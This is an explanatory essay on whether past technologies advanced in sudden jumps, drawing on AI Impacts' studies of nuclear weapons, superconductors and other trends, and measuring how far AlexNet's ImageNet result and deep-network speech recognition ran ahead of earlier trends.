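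The timing of the bomb also depended on money. Most physicists came to think nuclear weapons were plausible around 1939, and within a few years the United States was spending heavily on them. AI Impacts cites estimates of $20 billion and $26 billion for the Manhattan Project, in 2014 dollars. Grace thought this spending mostly brought the date forward rather than causing the jump. If the first workable bomb had to be very powerful, a project with less money would have produced the same jump some years later. She described her account as speculative.

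### The chain reaction is a different analogy

People who worried about AI were already comparing it to nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky, for instance, compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, the stack of uranium and graphite in an early reactor. Workers can add uranium to a pile for a long time with little effect, but once it reaches critical mass, the reaction grows faster than anyone can respond. The argument is that AI might similarly improve slowly until it is good enough to improve itself, and then improve much faster.

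Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, pointed out that this comparison concerns how one pile behaves as people add to it, not the jump in relative effectiveness equal to 6,000 years of earlier progress. That jump came from replacing one kind of explosive with another. Ordinary explosives also work by chain reactions, and they had improved slowly for a thousand years. For AI to repeat the jump, there would have to be a gap like the one between chemical and nuclear energy, with no intermediate kind of system to build. Grace saw no obvious equivalent.

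She also checked whether critical mass could explain the size of the jump, and found that it could explain very little. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if the power of nuclear weapons had climbed gradually over those years, each year would have brought about a thousand years of normal progress. In the February post, she gave critical mass a larger role, as the reason no weak bombs came first. Her two accounts are compatible if critical mass explains why the jump happened all at once and the energy gap explains why it was worth thousands of years of normal progress.

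This limits how much the bomb supports the discontinuity premise. Although it was the biggest jump in history, its size is not evidence that AI resembles a chain reaction. The chain-reaction argument is about feedback, and it needs evidence that AI research has a similar threshold. The history of explosives shows only that a technology can make thousands of years of progress at its previous rate in one jump when there is a natural gap in what is possible and no useful stopping point within it.

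### Power per kilogram and power per dollar

Two days later, in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015), Grace compared prices and found that the first nuclear weapons were no cheaper than conventional explosives. In the case study's figures, all in 2014 dollars, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton, and enough ammonium nitrate to do the same work cost about $5,600. Including development costs, spread over the nine bombs built by 1946, raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. The comparison is loose because the conventional prices leave out casings and fuses, and AI Impacts could not find a long enough record of prices to calculate a trend. Still, there is no sign of a jump in explosive energy per dollar.

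Grace guessed from this that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for every small improvement. Armies wanted light explosives, for example, but cared more about cost. If she was right, an AI system might leap ahead on some technical measure while its value to users stayed close to trend.

The bomb itself is a doubtful example, as she recognised. A single aircraft could deliver a nuclear weapon, but delivering the same explosive force with ordinary bombs took many aircraft and crews, which cost far more than the bombs. So the cost of destroying a city may have fallen abruptly even though the cost of the explosive did not. Armies ultimately cared about winning the war, and nobody has plotted a trend for that.

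A second explanation she considered for smooth progress is that people start a project as soon as it becomes worth doing, so very good bargains never have time to build up. The bomb doesn't fit this explanation, even though it was both very powerful and very expensive. Somebody would have to have looked at nuclear weapons earlier and decided that they cost too much, and nobody had, because until shortly before the war hardly any physicist thought they could be built.

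### Superconductors and penicillin

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists discovered the first one in 1911, and it had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin, about −269 °C. For the next 75 years they found materials that worked at slightly higher temperatures, and the standard theory appeared to set a limit of about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a superconducting ceramic, a surprising kind of material, and the record temperature began to rise quickly. In January 2015 Grace estimated that the jump equaled about 150 years of progress.

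The later case study, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, divides the jump into steps. The 1986 ceramic superconducted at 35 kelvin, 26 years ahead of trend. The next year another ceramic, YBCO, superconducted at 93 kelvin. At the old trend of about 0.41 kelvin a year, that gain of 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years. It took one year, so the discontinuity is 140 years. From then on the record rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times the earlier rate.

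Superconductors are in some ways a better model for a jump in AI than the bomb, because there was a warning. The material discovered in 1986 superconducted at a temperature only moderately above the old record, but it was an unexpected kind of material and it exceeded a temperature limit that physicists had taken seriously. Someone who understood why this was surprising, rather than just following the temperatures, had good reason to expect more and about a year to prepare for it.

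*Penicillin and syphilis* (Grace, 2015) examined penicillin, an obvious candidate for a sudden jump, and found no jump in its effect on syphilis. Doctors already had salvarsan, an arsenic drug, and treatments of the early 1940s worked for about 90% of the patients who completed them. Penicillin did no better at first. Deaths from syphilis eventually fell by 98%, but they fell gradually over decades. Grace added penicillin to AI Impacts' list of rejected candidates, and was also unconvinced that the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser, was a sudden jump.

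Grace was less sure about penicillin than the verdict suggests. The arsenic treatment was dangerous and took weeks of injections, and in the one set of figures she found, about three quarters of patients stopped before they had received enough of it. Almost everyone could finish a course of penicillin, which took about eight days. Penicillin may therefore have cured four times as many of the patients who started treatment as earlier drugs did. Grace thought that could be worth thirty years of progress or more, but she had no data to test it. The possible jump is a problem for her guess that progress is smoother on the measures people care about, since patients surely care more about being cured than about the cure rate among those who finished the arsenic treatment. When AI Impacts returned to the case, it still found no clear jump, partly because treatment had already been improving so fast.

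### What AI Impacts had found by 2020

In April 2020, well after the first agendas, Grace, in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), reported on 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Ten events had each caused a large and robust discontinuity in at least one trend:

| Event | Measure | Years of past progress | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | First of five record-breaking pyramids |
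| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
| The *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A faster cable |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Range mattered more than accuracy |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft gained enough range |
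| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | At least 100 | New design theory, busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight | About 7,000 | Nuclear energy replaced chemical |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
| YBCO, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | New class of materials |

Several of these jumps had little to do with new knowledge. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. As far as Grace could tell, it was built because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea. Germany built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, and it may have been possible to build one much earlier if anyone had wanted to. An AI developer could cause a similar jump by spending far more than anyone else had thought sensible.

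The transatlantic flight is more instructive. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the fastest ships. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, so aircraft didn't affect the transatlantic speed record until 1919, when one had the range to cross. Aircraft had become much faster by then, so the record jumped by sixteen years of gradual improvement in one day. Missiles caused another such jump in 1957, and Grace pointed out that someone watching the speed and range of rockets could have predicted it.

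The SAT solvers in Grace's earlier survey had also improved steadily on average while succeeding suddenly on particular problems. In such cases both premises are partly right. The ability arrives suddenly, as the discontinuity premise requires, but weaker systems exist beforehand and people can study them. Whether people get any warning depends on whether they are watching the underlying trend.

Jumps also tended to mark the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace described this as a quick observation that needed checking. If the pattern holds, people may need to prepare more for the faster progress after a jump than for the jump itself.

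### Why a third is too high

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust discontinuity. This share probably overstates how common such jumps are, because AI Impacts had gone looking for them. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the project collected about ninety suggestions from a Facebook question, a Quora question, personal contacts and the bounty, and also searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. It had not finished looking into about fifty of the suggestions. Researchers then chose what to measure partly by how likely it seemed to contain a jump.

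A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that only 2% of all technological trends contain a large jump, and that people are 20 times as likely to suggest a trend if it has one. Out of every 100 trends, the two with jumps would then draw as many suggestions as 40 trends without jumps. The other 98 have no jump, so trends with jumps would make up 40 ÷ (40 + 98), or 29%, of the suggestions. AI Impacts could therefore have found a share close to its 32% even if the true rate were 2%.

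AI Impacts calls its figure a loose upper bound because it chose trends for their jumps. It also studied certain trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest, which would make the figure too low, but this effect is probably smaller. The sample is less varied than it looks, because four of the ten events come from three closely related measures of how fast something could cross the Atlantic.

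Even without the selection problem, the same data give several base rates. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any year, or about 2% over twenty years. But such jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. The yearly rate looks more useful for estimating whether AI will jump in the next two decades, and the share of progress for estimating whether a particular level of ability will arrive as part of a jump. The yearly rate includes long stretches of ancient history when very little was happening, so it probably understates the rate for a field that is moving quickly.

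Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She revised her view because later suggestions were better and several jumps had turned up where nobody was particularly looking for them.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also helped AI Impacts with its data on ships, later tried to avoid the selection problem. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. He judged that 12 of the 50, or 24%, had a big discontinuity. He guessed that about a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving four of the 50, or 8%. For a technology that has a large jump, he put the chance of the jump happening in any given year at roughly 1%.

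Sempere's list was less biased, but his measurements were weaker. He relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement, and he admitted that someone interested in jumps might see too many of them. AI Impacts had investigated eight of the same technologies, which allows a small check on his judgements. Sempere thought seven of the eight plausibly had big jumps, while AI Impacts found large and robust ones in only three. If the same proportion held for his 12 big cases, about five of the 50 technologies on his list, or 10%, would have large and robust jumps. That is close to his own rounded estimate, though it depends on very few cases. He raised the chance to about 30% for AI, without claiming to have a principled way of doing so.

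### Choosing what to measure

Critics have complained that whether something counts as a jump depends on which measure and period the researcher picks. With enough measures to choose from, one can nearly always find a smooth one, such as the price of nuclear explosives. One can also find a jump, such as the 1858 telegraph, which represented 2,085 years of progress for a 140-character message. But the telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

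The shape of the earlier trend can matter as much to the size of a jump. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but warships had been growing along a hyperbola, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. The effect was smaller for superconductors. Soon after YBCO, another material raised the record by 12 kelvin, to 105 kelvin. AI Impacts counts this as a 10-year jump because YBCO had already raised the average rate of progress. At the rate before YBCO, it would have counted as 29 years.

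AI Impacts tried to limit this freedom by looking for measures of natural interest and leaving out contrived ones, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. It also labelled the robust jumps separately. Grace expected that further checking might change one or two of the ten events, and would have been surprised if it added or removed more than three. This makes the largest cases fairly reliable, but it helps much less with a moderate jump in a short or noisy record, the kind of record that machine learning benchmarks usually provide.

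A strict test can also exclude large jumps that are poorly recorded. AI Impacts did not count the fall in book prices after the printing press as a robust jump, because its price record was short and prices had fallen similarly when paper replaced parchment. Sempere thought this showed that the test was excluding real jumps along with doubtful ones.

Critics also asked who was supposed to be surprised, since a few specialists may watch a number rise steadily for years while governments and the public notice nothing until the results arrive. A smooth curve is useful to safety researchers only if someone measures the right thing and understands what it means at the time, not decades later. Disagreements like this are hard to settle with more data. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about the future of AI are largely philosophical disagreements about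 the history and future of technological change.

Only two of the 38 trends, chess ratings and image recognition, were about AI, and neither had a discontinuity of even ten years. AI Impacts also wanted someone to measure the recent jump in Go programs, adjusting for hardware, and considered this a particularly important case. Sempere quoted the request in an earlier study, *Discontinuous Progress*.

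## Image recognition and the 2012 ImageNet result

Image recognition was one of the two AI trends that AI Impacts studied. In 2012 a network now called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate about ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. The result shocked people in the field and set off the boom in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. But it was only about three to six years ahead of the earlier trend.

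### An old method on a much larger scale

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her students released in 2009 after paying online workers to label them. A yearly contest began in 2010. Each team received the same 1.2 million labelled photographs, covering 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored its program on other photographs whose labels they withheld. The usual score is the top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is not among a program's five best guesses.

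*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports winning error rates of 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet won. The 2012 runner-up had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's. With about 100,000 test images, luck could account for only a small fraction of a percentage point. AlexNet also won a harder task, in which programs had to show where the object was. Its error rate on that task was about 34%, against 50% for the runner-up, according to the results page (ImageNet, 2012).

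Most of the other teams wrote rules for summarising the edges, textures and colours in small patches of an image, then trained a fairly simple classifier on the summaries. AlexNet, a convolutional network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto, learned which features to use from the pixels. The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter detects a simple pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so they can detect larger and more complicated patterns. During training, an algorithm compares the network's prediction with the correct label and slightly adjusts the strength of every connection to reduce the error.

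AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type Yann LeCun had developed about twenty years earlier. By the mid-1990s banks were using such networks to read cheques. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a later history, compares AlexNet with a network LeCun described in 1998. LeCun's had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Training a network that large required far more labelled images than anyone had in the 1990s, as well as graphics processors (GPUs), chips made for video games that do many simple calculations at once.

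The Toronto team measured the effect of several of its improvements separately and reported the results in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). Spreading a larger network over two GPUs reduced the top-5 error by 1.2 points compared with a network half as wide on one GPU. Balancing the neurons' outputs also reduced it by 1.2 points, and changing how layers summarise their inputs reduced it by 0.3. A simpler type of neuron made training several times faster, without which the team could not have experimented with such large networks. None of the measured gains comes close to ten points by itself. The large drop in error came from making the network much larger and adding many modest improvements.

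### Why AlexNet has two scores

Accounts give AlexNet's error as either 16.4% or 15.3%. Both are official results from the team's two main entries. A single network of the standard design got 18.2% of the images wrong. The first entry averaged the predictions of five similar networks, trained only on the images the organisers supplied, and got 16.4% wrong. The second entry added two networks that had first been trained on the whole ImageNet collection of the time, about 15 million images in 22,000 categories. The seven networks together got 15.3% wrong.

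The 16.4% figure is better for measuring a trend because it doesn't depend on extra data. It still includes the benefit of averaging, but other teams also combined several classifiers.

### Three estimates of one jump

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates the size of the jump in three ways. The calculation dates from 2020, but the safety researchers who wrote the first agendas could have done it, because it needs only the three winning scores.

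The simplest version uses the raw error and assumes that it had been falling by the same number of points each year:

old rate = 28.2 − 25.8 = 2.4 points a year

gain in 2012 = 25.8 − 16.4 = 9.4 points

9.4 ÷ 2.4 − 1 ≈ 2.9 years

The 1 is the year that actually passed. AI Impacts rounds the result to 3 years.

A steady fall in points is not very plausible, though, because going from 50% to 49% is much easier than going from 2% to 1%. Taking the logarithm of the error treats equal percentage cuts as equal progress. In base 2, one unit is a halving of the error:

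old rate = log₂(28.2 ÷ 25.8) ≈ 0.128 halvings a year

gain in 2012 = log₂(25.8 ÷ 16.4) ≈ 0.654 halvings

0.654 ÷ 0.128 − 1 ≈ 4.1 years

The last version uses the reciprocal, 1 divided by the error, which is the average number of images a program gets through per mistake. That number was 3.55 in 2010, 3.88 in 2011 and 6.10 in 2012:

old rate = 3.88 − 3.55 = 0.33 images a year

gain in 2012 = 6.10 − 3.88 = 2.22 images

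2.22 ÷ 0.33 − 1 ≈ 5.7 years

All three results are below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. Using the 15.3% entry instead raises them only to about 3, 5 and 7 years.

The bigger problem is that the rate of progress before AlexNet is estimated from a single step between two contests. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". If the 2011 winner's error had been 27.0% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been about 8 years ahead of the trend in raw error, about 10 using the logarithm and about 14 using the reciprocal. The jump would then have counted as moderate rather than small on the last two measures.

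The organisers also changed some of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and again in 2012, so the three winners did not face quite the same test. However, Krizhevsky and his colleagues also ran their network on the 2010 test images. It got 17.0% wrong, against 28.2% for the 2010 winner and 25.7% for the best previously published method, from 2011. The same three calculations on these figures give about 2.5, 3.5 and 5 years. The category changes therefore did not cause the jump, though this check also relies on only one earlier step.

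### The longer record

An older contest, PASCAL VOC, ran every year from 2006 to 2012 and asked programs to recognise 20 kinds of object, such as buses, cats and potted plants. Until 2008 it used new images each year, so a better score might have meant easier pictures. From 2009 the organisers kept the old images and added to them. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues could therefore compare every entry from 2009 to 2012 on the same test in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*. They found important progress, but it was often less steady than one might expect. They thought promising new ideas might need time to mature before they improved scores. Grace had reprinted the contest's charts in her 2013 survey and noted that progress in locating objects was slow in 2011.

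The gain of 2.4 points between the first two ImageNet contests is a poor estimate of the normal rate of progress, because the pace varied from year to year. PASCAL VOC used a different task and scoring method, so it can't provide a better estimate.

PASCAL VOC was also too small to reveal much about large networks. In 2012 it had 11,540 labelled images for developing programs, about 1% as many as ImageNet supplied. AlexNet was so large that it tended to memorise its training images even when there were 1.2 million, and its developers needed special techniques to prevent this. Someone who followed only PASCAL VOC would have seen several years of uneven progress with hand-designed methods and little sign of what a large network could do with a hundred times as many images.

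### What safety researchers knew by 2013

Safety researchers could read about the ImageNet result in Grace's survey, which listed it under anecdotal evidence on jumps in vision. Grace quoted an email that LeCun had sent that year to Chris Hallquist, who was helping her collect information. LeCun wrote that the whole field was "stunned" to see an error of 15% when everyone else was getting 25%.

LeCun described the method behind the 2012 ImageNet result as his "good old convolutional net" with a few tricks. He gave most of the credit to very efficient GPU code, which let the team train a network in about a week on one machine. This speed allowed them to spend eight months testing many variations on a large set of images. LeCun had an obvious interest in crediting his own invention, but the published details of the network match his account.

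Ernest Davis, whose account of diminishing returns also comes from an email to Hallquist, made an exception for this result. He cited Hinton's success as a recent example of a "startling" improvement but attributed it to the PASCAL VOC contest, evidently meaning ImageNet. The mistake is understandable because the ImageNet contest began as part of PASCAL VOC.

Grace did not calculate how far ahead of trend the result was. She wrote in her summary only that progress on some vision tasks had recently been faster, so readers could not tell whether the exception was large enough to matter.

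LeCun's email supports the discontinuity premise in one respect: the ingredients already existed separately, and a small team surprised the field by combining them. This is a small example of the situation Bostrom described, in which only one piece is missing. But the ingredients had not all been available for long. ImageNet came out in 2009, so nobody could have trained this network on it more than about three years earlier. That may be one reason the jump was not larger.

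The case also resembles the first transatlantic flights. Convolutional networks had been improving on small images for years, and by 2012 the best programs misread fewer than 0.3% of handwritten digits. The networks did not affect the ImageNet record until they were large enough to cope with ordinary photographs. Someone following neural networks and GPUs might have had some warning, but most vision researchers did not follow them. They believed a vision system needed careful design by hand, as Krizhevsky and his colleagues recalled when their paper was reprinted in 2017. Li has written that she saw neural networks as a "dusty artifact" and that, after two years of small gains, she had begun to wonder whether ImageNet had failed.

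### A single jump or a faster trend

In 2013 it was still unclear whether the result was a one-off gain from switching to a better method, after which progress would return to its old pace, or the start of a faster trend. Davis's description of diminishing returns would roughly suggest a one-off gain. The Toronto team expected further gains, writing in 2012 that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

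The two readings predict very different error rates. The winning error fell by about 9% of its value in 2011 and by 36% in 2012. Starting from AlexNet's 16.4%, the predictions compare with the later winners as follows:

| Year | One-off jump, then 9% a year | Faster trend of 36% a year | Actual winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 15.0% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 13.7% | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 12.6% | 4.2% | 3.57% |

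The final figure, given in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), is for a network called ResNet. The organisers announced the result on 10 December 2015, according to ImageNet (2015).

The faster trend was already closer to the actual error in 2013 and matched it almost exactly in 2014. In percentage terms, 2012 was unexceptional compared with the years that followed, since the error fell by an even larger percentage in both 2014 and 2015. In percentage points, 2012 does stand out as a jump. The error fell by 9.4 points that year and then by an average of 4.3 points a year, which was still nearly twice the old pace.

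A test for large single steps can miss a speedup spread over several years, like this one. Measured logarithmically, the error fell as much between 2011 and 2015 as it would have in 22 years at the old rate. This put the field 18 years ahead of its earlier trend, and only about 4 of those years came from AlexNet's victory. The 18-year figure is uncertain because the old rate is, but most of the lead clearly built up afterward.

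Russakovsky and colleagues tested two people on the ImageNet contest's images, and the better one, who had practised on a few hundred images, got 5.1% wrong. The 2015 winning program's error rate was well below that. A forecaster in 2011 who assumed that error would keep falling by the same number of percentage points each year would have expected programs to reach 5.1% around 2020. Assuming the same proportional fall each year would have given about 2029.

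That comparison with people is rough. The second annotator got 12.0% wrong, a level the winning program had reached by 2013. In October 2020, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* added the scores of five people with no special training, whose median error was 19%. AlexNet was the first contest entry to beat that median. On these figures, programs took more than 14 years from LeCun's 1998 network to reach the level of an untrained person, and only three more to pass a trained one. Five volunteers are a very small sample, but the difference between the two periods is large.

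Part of the faster progress came from increased effort. Within a year or two of the contest, most vision researchers switched to deep networks, and large companies began using them in products. Grace's assumption of a stable number of researchers may hold for a year like 2012, when one small team was responsible for the result, but it fails for the years that followed. The success attracted people and money. Bostrom expected this response when AI reaches human level, but here it came much earlier.

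Other groups soon caught up with the Toronto team. The team published its GPU code, and Google bought the company that Hinton and his two students had formed. In 2012, Oxford's Visual Geometry Group used hand-designed features and got 27.0% of the images wrong. It came second in 2014 with a deep network that got 7.3% wrong.

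## Speech recognition from 2009 to 2016

Speech researchers adopted deep networks slightly before vision researchers. In 2011 a deep network made about a third fewer errors in transcribing telephone conversations than an older system trained on the same recordings. AlexNet's jump is hard to measure against the earlier trend because ImageNet had held only two previous contests. Speech recognition error rates had been recorded since the 1990s, but they had fallen very little in the years before 2011, and almost any improvement can look enormous against a nearly flat trend.

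### The part that deep networks replaced

A speech recogniser of about 2009 had an acoustic model, a language model and a search program. The acoustic model judged how well the sound fitted a proposed sequence of words. The language model estimated how likely people were to say those words at all, mostly from counts of short word sequences in large collections of text. The search program looked for the word sequence W that best accounted for the sound A:

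best W = the W with the highest P(A | W) × P(W)

The acoustic model supplied the first probability and the language model the second.

The acoustic model itself combined two methods. A hidden Markov model treated each word as a chain of short states, so that it could match both fast and slow speakers. A Gaussian mixture model, which adds together many bell-shaped curves, scored how well each slice of sound, about a fortieth of a second long, fitted each state. Deep networks replaced only the Gaussian mixtures, as Hinton, Deng and colleagues explain in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012), a joint paper by groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. A typical network took in eleven slices at once and gave a probability for each of several thousand states. The search needed the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, so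 engineers divided by how common each state was:

P(sound | state) ∝ P(state | sound) ÷ P(state)

Everything else could stay the same, which made it easy to compare the old and new methods fairly.

Around 1990, researchers had some success in speech recognition with neural networks that had a single hidden layer, but the gains were too small to displace Gaussian mixtures, and nobody could yet train deeper networks on much data. The revival began in 2009 on TIMIT, a small test of recognising individual speech sounds. A six-layer network got 22.4% of the sounds wrong, compared with 21.7% for a well-tuned system of the old kind and 20.7% for a better version of the network. Microsoft then tried deep networks on 24 hours of voice searches, and the share of sentences with an error fell from 36.2% to 30.4%. These results gave anyone following the tests some warning of the later gains.

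### Telephone calls and Moore's plateau

Speech recognition is usually scored by word error rate, which is the number of words a recogniser gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Much of the early record comes from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* describes a series of tests that began in 2002, but NIST had been testing speech recognisers for years before that. The tests got harder over time, moving from small vocabularies to newspaper text read aloud, then to broadcast news and telephone conversations.

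The two most important collections of telephone calls here are Switchboard, in which pairs of strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. In NIST's autumn 1997 test, the best error rates were 35.1% on a Switchboard collection and 53.7% on CallHome, according to results listed by ISIP, a university signal-processing group. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives the record error rate on Switchboard as 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000 and 15.2% in 2004. These figures come from separate evaluations that used different recordings, so they show only a rough trend.

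Safety researchers could read a gloomier summary in Grace's 2013 survey. She reported the view of Roger K. Moore, a speech researcher, that progress was slowing and that error rates in conversational speech appeared to be levelling off at 20–50%. She also cited Moore's *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners* (2003) on how much training data existing methods would need to eliminate errors. On broadcast news, each doubling of the data had cut the error rate by about the same number of percentage points. If that continued, the error rate would reach zero after between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings (about 70 to 1,100 years of continuous speech).

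Moore's range started too high for calls between strangers, on which IBM had reached a 15.2% error rate in 2004. It was about right for harder material such as YouTube videos, where Google's older system got 52.3% of the words wrong. He was also right that progress had slowed. But Grace published his view in August 2013, two years after deep networks had begun to lower error rates, and her section on transcription doesn't mention them.

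### A third fewer errors

The main result came from Microsoft. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) describes a network trained on about 300 hours of Switchboard calls and tested on calls from Fisher, a similar collection. The network got 18.5% of the words wrong, compared with 27.4% for the old acoustic model.

A follow-up paper, Seide, Li and colleagues' *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription* (2011), shows where the gain came from. It uses the Switchboard half of the Hub5'00 test, on which the old model had an error rate of 23.6%. A network with one hidden layer that took a single slice of sound at a time as input did worse, at 26.0%. Adding the neighbouring slices to the input reduced the error to 22.4%, and rearranging the same number of parameters into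 seven layers reduced it to 17.1%. Smaller refinements brought it to 16.1%. The team later learned that 36 of the 40 speakers in this test also appeared in the training calls, but the Fisher test had no such overlap and showed almost the same improvement.

Hinton and colleagues compared old and new systems on five tasks, with two test sets for Switchboard:

| Task | Older system | Deep network | Errors removed |
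|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard training, Fisher test | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Switchboard training, Hub5'00 test | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
| Google voice input | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (sentence errors) | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The well-known one-third reduction in errors is the largest in the table. The same basic change removed only 7% of the errors on broadcast news, where IBM had already adapted the older system to each speaker and tuned it heavily. Hinton and colleagues wrote that the biggest advance in their field was a method for training hidden Markov models, introduced nearly four decades earlier, rather than deep networks.

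These comparisons also don't show how much the best score improved. Microsoft's best older system scored 18.6% on the Fisher test and 17.1% on Hub5'00. It used about 2,000 hours of calls, adapted to each speaker and went over the recordings several times. The deep network beat it by only 0.1 points on Fisher and 1.0 on Hub5'00, but did so in a single pass with less than a sixth of the data, so a specialist had good reason to expect much better results soon. Similarly, the superconducting ceramic of 1986 was more remarkable for the kind of material it was than for the record it set.

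### Dividing by a nearly flat trend

To express the 2011 result in years of past progress, one has to choose both a gain and an earlier rate. The gain on Hub5'00 was 7.5 points over the old model with the same data, or 1.0 point over Microsoft's best older system. For the earlier rate, the IBM history gives 4.7 points a year from 1995 to 2000 and about 1.0 from 2000 to 2004. A third estimate compares the 19.3% that Cambridge University scored in the 2000 evaluation, from which the Hub5'00 test comes, with Microsoft's 17.1% in 2011:

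old rate = (19.3 − 17.1) ÷ 11 = 0.2 points a year

7.5 ÷ 0.2 − 1 = 36.5 years

The other combinations give very different answers, and the last row uses an invented rate to show what happens as the trend gets flatter still:

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Jump from a 7.5-point gain | Jump from a 1.0-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 4.7 | 0.6 years | None |
| 2000–2004 | 1.0 | 6 years | None |
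| 2000–2011 | 0.2 | 36.5 years | 4 years |
| Invented, almost flat | 0.05 | 149 years | 19 years |

The same experiment can count as no discontinuity, a moderate one or, with a slightly flatter trend, a large one. If the old trend's rate is exactly zero, the formula gives no result, because that trend would never have reached the new level.

Small errors in the old scores also matter much more when the trend is flat. If Microsoft's older system had scored 18.1% instead of 17.1%, the 36.5 years would become 68, and if it had scored 16.1%, they would become 25. A different choice of training data or a few more months of tuning could easily move a score by a point. Microsoft also may not have had the best older system in the world. If another system was better, the true rate of progress was higher and the jump smaller.

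AI Impacts compares each new record with the last one, so the 1.0-point gain fits its method better. On that basis, the 2011 result was at most a few years ahead of trend. The 7.5-point gain better measures how much the new method improved on the old one, but it isn't a gain over the previous record, so dividing it by the rate at which records had been falling doesn't show how far ahead of trend the result was.

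### The five years after 2011

Hub5'00 makes it possible to follow later progress on one set of recordings:

| Date | System | Switchboard half | CallHome half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Microsoft, older acoustic model | 17.1% | – |
| 2011 | Microsoft, deep network | 16.1% | – |
| 2013 | Karel Veselý's group | 12.6% | 24.1% |
| 2014 | IBM | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| December 2014 | Baidu, Deep Speech | 12.6% | 19.3% |
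| May 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 14.1% |
| April 2016 | IBM | 6.6% | 12.2% |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.0% (2017 revision) |

The error rate fell from 16.1% to 5.9% in five years, an average fall of about 18% a year. The first deep network's 32% improvement over the old model was a big step, but later researchers made about as much progress every two years on average.

Comparing error rates directly avoids the trouble with division. If the best older error rate, 17.1%, had kept falling by 0.2 percentage points a year, it would have been about 16% in 2016. At the faster pace of 2000–2004, it would have been about 12%. The actual figure was 5.9%, so progress clearly sped up compared with either pace.

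Baidu's system had the most radical new design. In *Deep Speech*, Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014) trained a network to turn sound directly into letters, without hidden Markov models or a pronunciation dictionary. On its own, the network produced phrases such as "arther n tickets for the game", which a separate language model corrected to "are there any tickets for the game". Deep Speech had an error rate of 16.0% on the whole of Hub5'00, against 18.4% for the best published result. But it made more errors than IBM's system on the Switchboard half, and with only 300 hours of training calls its overall error rate was 25.9%, no better than a good Gaussian system. The new design needed far more data to compete, and its results with that data were still close to the existing trend.

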